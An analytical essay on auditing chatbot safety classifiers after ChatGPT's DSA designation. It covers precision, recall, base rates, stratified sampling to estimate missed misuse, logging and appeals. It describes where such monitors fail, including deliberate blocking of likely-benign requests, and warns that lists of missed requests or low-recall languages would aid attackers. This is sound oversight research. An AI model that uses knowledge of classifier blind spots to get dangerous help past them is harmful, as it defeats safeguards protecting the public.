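On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It must meet extra duties by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). These include yearly audits and access for researchers (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

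The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear whether the duties also extend to ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system", but they point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. The DSA's language breakdown may not apply to ChatGPT, because Article 42(2) requires it of very large platforms, not search engines.

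OpenAI and Anthropic have filled in the common template for 2025, with different scopes. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT's chat interface among the services covered. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, and the company notes that the template doesn't always suit such a service. Neither company's overview discusses accuracy, precision or recall.

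OpenAI's letter also shows how much a count can depend on recording practices. The company logged warnings to users as service suspensions, and it counted two actions if it both removed an item and closed the account behind it. Comparing its suspensions with another company's could easily mislead readers.

### Where the comparison with moderation holds

Safety classifiers on AI models face the same base-rate and language problems as content moderation, because misuse is rare, like hate speech in a random sample of posts, and people use chatbots in many languages.

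Labels are at least as contentious. In Fable's biology safeguards, Anthropic deliberately blocks three kinds of request: harmful ones, dual-use research, and a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign. Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 flags:

| Type of request | Flags |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 |
| Dual-use research that the policy covers | 3,500 |
| Very likely benign, within the safety margin | 4,000 |
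| Clearly benign | 2,000 |

Precision is 5% if only harmful requests count as correct flags, 40% if dual-use research counts too, and 80% if requests within the safety margin also count. Anthropic's wording could support more than one of these figures. Its August post describes low-risk requests within the margin as false positives. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", which could exclude requests it blocks on purpose, such as a virologist's question that is sent to the weaker model.

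### Where it fails

Outsiders could judge Bluesky's posts again because the posts are public. But normally only the company and the user can see a conversation with an AI model, so there are no bystanders to report what the classifier missed, and a user who wants dangerous help is unlikely to report getting it.

Reports may not achieve much even when users send them. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) used OpenAI's reporting form to report harmful answers that ChatGPT had given to a test account posing as a 13-year-old. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* suggests that user reports would be a weak basis for estimating misses, though it covers how OpenAI handled the complaints and isn't evidence about classifier errors.

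Users may also not know that a classifier has flagged them. Only after a backlash did Anthropic agree to tell people when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). OpenAI "may notify" people when it takes action over their content or activity. People can't appeal a decision they don't know about, so a classifier that flags them without telling them could have few appeals even if it makes many false positives.

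Missing one harmful answer from an AI model can also do much more harm than missing one insult on a platform. A single answer that helps someone build a biological weapon could matter more than all the other misses combined. An overall recall of 95% is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the missed 5% are the less serious cases. Auditors would need to sort misuse by severity and report recall separately for each level.

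### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose people send an AI model 10 million requests, 1,000 of which are misuse. The classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,999 | 10,949 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,051 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,949 flags are correct, a precision of about 9%, even though the classifier doesn't flag 99.9% of harmless requests. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500.

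Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. It may be tolerable if a weaker model answers the flagged question, but if the company closed an account after a single flag, most of the people it banned would be innocent.

Precision depends on the real number of misuses, which is unknown. With 100 misuses instead of 1,000, the same classifier would have a precision of about 0.9%. At Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05%, 10 million requests would produce 5,000 flags. If 1,000 of the 10 million requests were misuse, precision could not exceed 20%, even if the classifier caught every misuse.

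An auditor can estimate precision with little work by reviewing a random sample of flagged requests. In a sample of 1,000, reviewers would find about 87 misuses, which gives a 95% confidence interval for precision of roughly 7% to 10.5%. The sample contains none of the 50 misuses that the classifier missed, so the auditor can't use it to estimate the number missed.

### Why a clean random sample proves little

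To look for misses, the auditor draws 3,000 unflagged requests at random, and reviewers find no misuse. When reviewers find no misuse in *n* randomly drawn requests, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true share is about 3/*n*, which is 0.1% here. That limit corresponds to about 10,000 misses among all the unflagged requests, while the true number is 50.

The sample therefore can't distinguish a good classifier from a terrible one. If the classifier had missed 10,000 misuses and caught 950, its recall would be about 9%, and a clean sample would only just rule that out. A clean result is also very likely, because the sample has only a 1.5% chance of containing any of the 50 misses. If it did contain one, the estimated number of misses would be about 3,300 instead of zero.

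Increasing the sample size improves the estimate slowly. To put an upper limit of 100 on the estimated number of misses, reviewers would have to read 300,000 unflagged requests and find no misses. That would take 25,000 hours at five minutes per request, and the sample would probably contain at least one of the 50 misses anyway.

Reviewers' mistakes distort the result here too. If reviewers wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless requests, they would add about three misses to the sample, or 10,000 after scaling up. Experts therefore have to confirm every suspected miss before it enters the calculation.

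A small set of known misuse examples also can't establish a very low miss rate. If a developer has 200 verified dangerous requests and the classifier catches them all, the true miss rate on requests of that kind could still be about 1.5%. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) describes a related limit on choosing a threshold. Standard methods work only if the acceptable miss rate is at least one divided by the number of known dangerous requests, or 0.5% in this case. The paper proposes going lower with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates events rarer than any in the data. This requires assumptions about the rarest cases that the 200 examples can't fully test.

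### Sampling where misses are likely

A better sample uses the classifier's own scores. Many misses probably score just below the threshold, so reviewers read a larger share of those requests and then weight the results to correct for it. If the auditor divides the unflagged requests into score bands, the estimate is:

estimated misses = sum over all bands of (*N* / *n*) × *m*

Here, *N* is the number of unflagged requests in a band, *n* is the number that reviewers read, and *m* is the number of misuses they find. If reviewers read one in seven of the unflagged requests in a band, each misuse they find counts as seven.

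Suppose 40 of the 50 misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests. The auditor again has 3,000 requests reviewed but takes half of them from that band:

| Band | Requests | True misses | Reviewed | Expected finds | Weight of each find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores below the threshold | 10,000 | 40 | 1,500 | 6 | 6.7 |
| All other unflagged requests | 9,979,051 | 10 | 1,500 | 0.0015 | 6,653 |

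In a typical audit, reviewers find about six misses in the top band and none in the other. The estimate is 40 misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 87 for the top band. This result is far more informative than finding nothing, and the developer also has six real mistakes to study.

How much sampling by score band improves the estimate depends on how well the score ranks misses above other requests. With simple random sampling, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth over many repeated audits) is about 408 requests. Sampling by score band reduces it to 258 in this example, and nearly all of the remaining error comes from the ten misses with low scores. If all 50 misses were in the top band, the standard error would be 17.

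The method also makes the estimate less precise, because reviewers now read only 1,500 requests from the lower band. If they find no misses there, the upper limit is about 20,000 misses instead of 10,000. I would still keep half the reviews in the lower band, since misses with low scores are the ones the classifier gets most wrong.

An auditor with a slightly larger budget could read 3,000 requests from the lower band and 1,500 from the top band. Reviewers could also use a second, separately trained model to rescore the lower band and help them find requests to which the first model gave very inaccurate scores.

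Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide items into bands and give each item its own probability of selection. Each error found counts as one divided by its probability of selection, adjusted for the size of its band. The estimate is unbiased only if every possible error has some chance of selection, so an auditor can't skip low-scoring items entirely.

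The method was tested on six datasets. In the best highlighted case, handwritten digits with 100 labels, it was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, selecting by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, and adding bands fixed this. On another set of digits, adding bands made score-based selection less efficient. All the classifiers tested made errors on at least 0.44% of items. That is almost 900 times the share of misses among unflagged requests in the example, so the gains may not carry over to errors that rare.

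*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) applies the same idea to finding the few paragraphs about wages in a central bank's notes on its talks with companies. In 1,000 simulated checks, weighted sampling reduced the variance of measured recall by a factor of almost three.

### An audit design

Each part of the following design addresses a failure in the moderation data:

| Requirement | Failure it addresses |
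|---|---|
| Fixed definitions | Platforms' recall figures, from 0.0015 to 0.9996, seem to measure different things |
| Logged score, threshold and version | The Transparency Database has no field for any of them |
| Random re-review of flagged and unflagged items | Google Shopping counted every uncontested action as correct |
| Independent labels | Platforms' own reviewers decide what counts as a mistake |
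| Samples for each language | Several platforms reported by country instead |
| Appeals with denominators | A 30% reversal rate fits almost any error rate |
| Raw counts | LinkedIn reported zero reversals out of zero appeals as a 0% error rate |

Before anyone draws a sample, the developer and auditor should agree on whether the unit is a request, a session or an account, and whether blocking a request in the safety margin counts as an error. Otherwise a company can treat one measure as another, as TikTok did when it presented a slightly higher "accuracy rate" as an improvement in "precision and consistency".

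For every request, the system should log the score, the threshold, the classifier's version, the policy's version and what happened next. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists ten questions that a record must answer for a reader to explain a decision, know its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. The Transparency Database's format answers four in full and two in part. The four it leaves out include whether anyone can re-derive the decision and how to challenge it. Of the 25 real statements of reasons that Brandes also examined, 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. That count is rough because the sample was small and a language model did the coding, though Brandes checked it.

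A log that looks complete can still contain false entries or omit requests. The auditor should therefore compare the number of logged requests with a separate count, such as one from billing records, and draw the sample without the developer's help.

Audits need version numbers because developers retrain classifiers often. If a classifier flagged 1% of biology questions for three months and 0.15% for the next three, the half-year average of about 0.6% would not match either version's rate.

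They also make possible a test that needs far fewer reviews. Suppose the old version of a classifier flags 100,000 requests and the new, more lenient one flags only 15,000 of them. Any misuse that the change lets through must be among the other 85,000. If reviewers read a random 3,000 of those and find no misuse, they can be 95% confident that the change let through at most about 85 misuses. This limit is much tighter than the one from reviewing 3,000 of all unflagged requests, because the pool is smaller. Anthropic could run this test on its August update by applying both versions to the same traffic.

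Reviewers should judge flagged and unflagged requests mixed together, without seeing the score or the original decision. Reviewers of biology or cybersecurity requests need to be specialists, and the developer shouldn't be able to choose or overrule reviewers. The auditor should publish how often reviewers disagreed, since a precision of 40% means little if two experts often label the same request differently.

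By sampling each language separately, an auditor can detect false positives more easily than misses. If 0.5% of the 10 million requests are in Danish, those 50,000 requests would include about 50 false flags and five misuses. If the false positive rate in Danish were three times as high, there would be about 150 false flags, and the auditor would notice the increase from the totals without reading any conversations. Five misuses are far too few to estimate recall, so experts could write the same 300 test requests in each language. If recall on this test were 95%, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points, but the result would apply to the test requests and not to live traffic.

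For appeals, the developer should publish how many people a classifier affected, how many of them the developer notified, how many appealed and how many won. AI companies need to report the number notified because they can't assume that everyone affected was told, as platforms usually can in their moderation reports. The developer should also count bans that began with a classifier separately from bans over location or payment.

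Raw counts of requests, flags, reviews and confirmed misuses in each band let readers recalculate precision, the estimated misses and the margins of error. Averages can mislead without these counts. For example, OpenAI calculates a category's median response time as the median of its subcategories' medians, without weighting them by volume. If one subcategory had 10,000 cases with a median of one hour and two others had five cases each with a median of 100 hours, the category's median would be 100 hours.

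### Privacy, cost and attackers

The audit requires strangers to read private conversations, nearly all of them harmless. Reviewers who read 4,500 of 10 million requests see only about one in 2,200, but those may include questions about an illness or a marriage. Reviewers could work inside the developer's systems, on text without names or account details, and see only as much of each conversation as they need. Limiting context can make their judgments less reliable, because the researchers who judged Bluesky replies without their context disagreed with its moderators more often.

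Some conversations will be unavailable to auditors. For example, OpenAI doesn't normally keep content from business customers under "zero data retention", for whom it has separate safeguards, so reviewers may be unable to examine those requests later. The developer should at least publish the share of its traffic that the audit leaves out, since a classifier's record on consumer chats may not apply to business use.

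An audit costs little compared with running such a service. Reviewing 1,000 flagged and 4,500 unflagged requests at five minutes each takes about 460 hours, or three times that if three people judge every request. Most of the extra work could be avoided by having one reviewer read the whole sample and two specialists check every suspected misuse and a random tenth of the rest. However, the specialists would not see most of the misuse that the first reviewer failed to recognise.

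Publishing a classifier's errors could also help people who want to misuse the model. Overall rates seem fairly safe to publish, and Anthropic has already published flag rates and how it set some thresholds. A list of missed requests, or of the topics and languages with the lowest recall, would be much more useful to an attacker. The auditor could give those details to the developer and the regulator, and publish only the totals by severity.

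If an auditor withholds a classifier's recall for each language, the people who depend on the classifier can't see the figure that matters most to them. A fixed deadline would limit the damage. The developer would get, say, 90 days to retrain the classifier, and the auditor would then publish the recall for each language along with the results of a new test.
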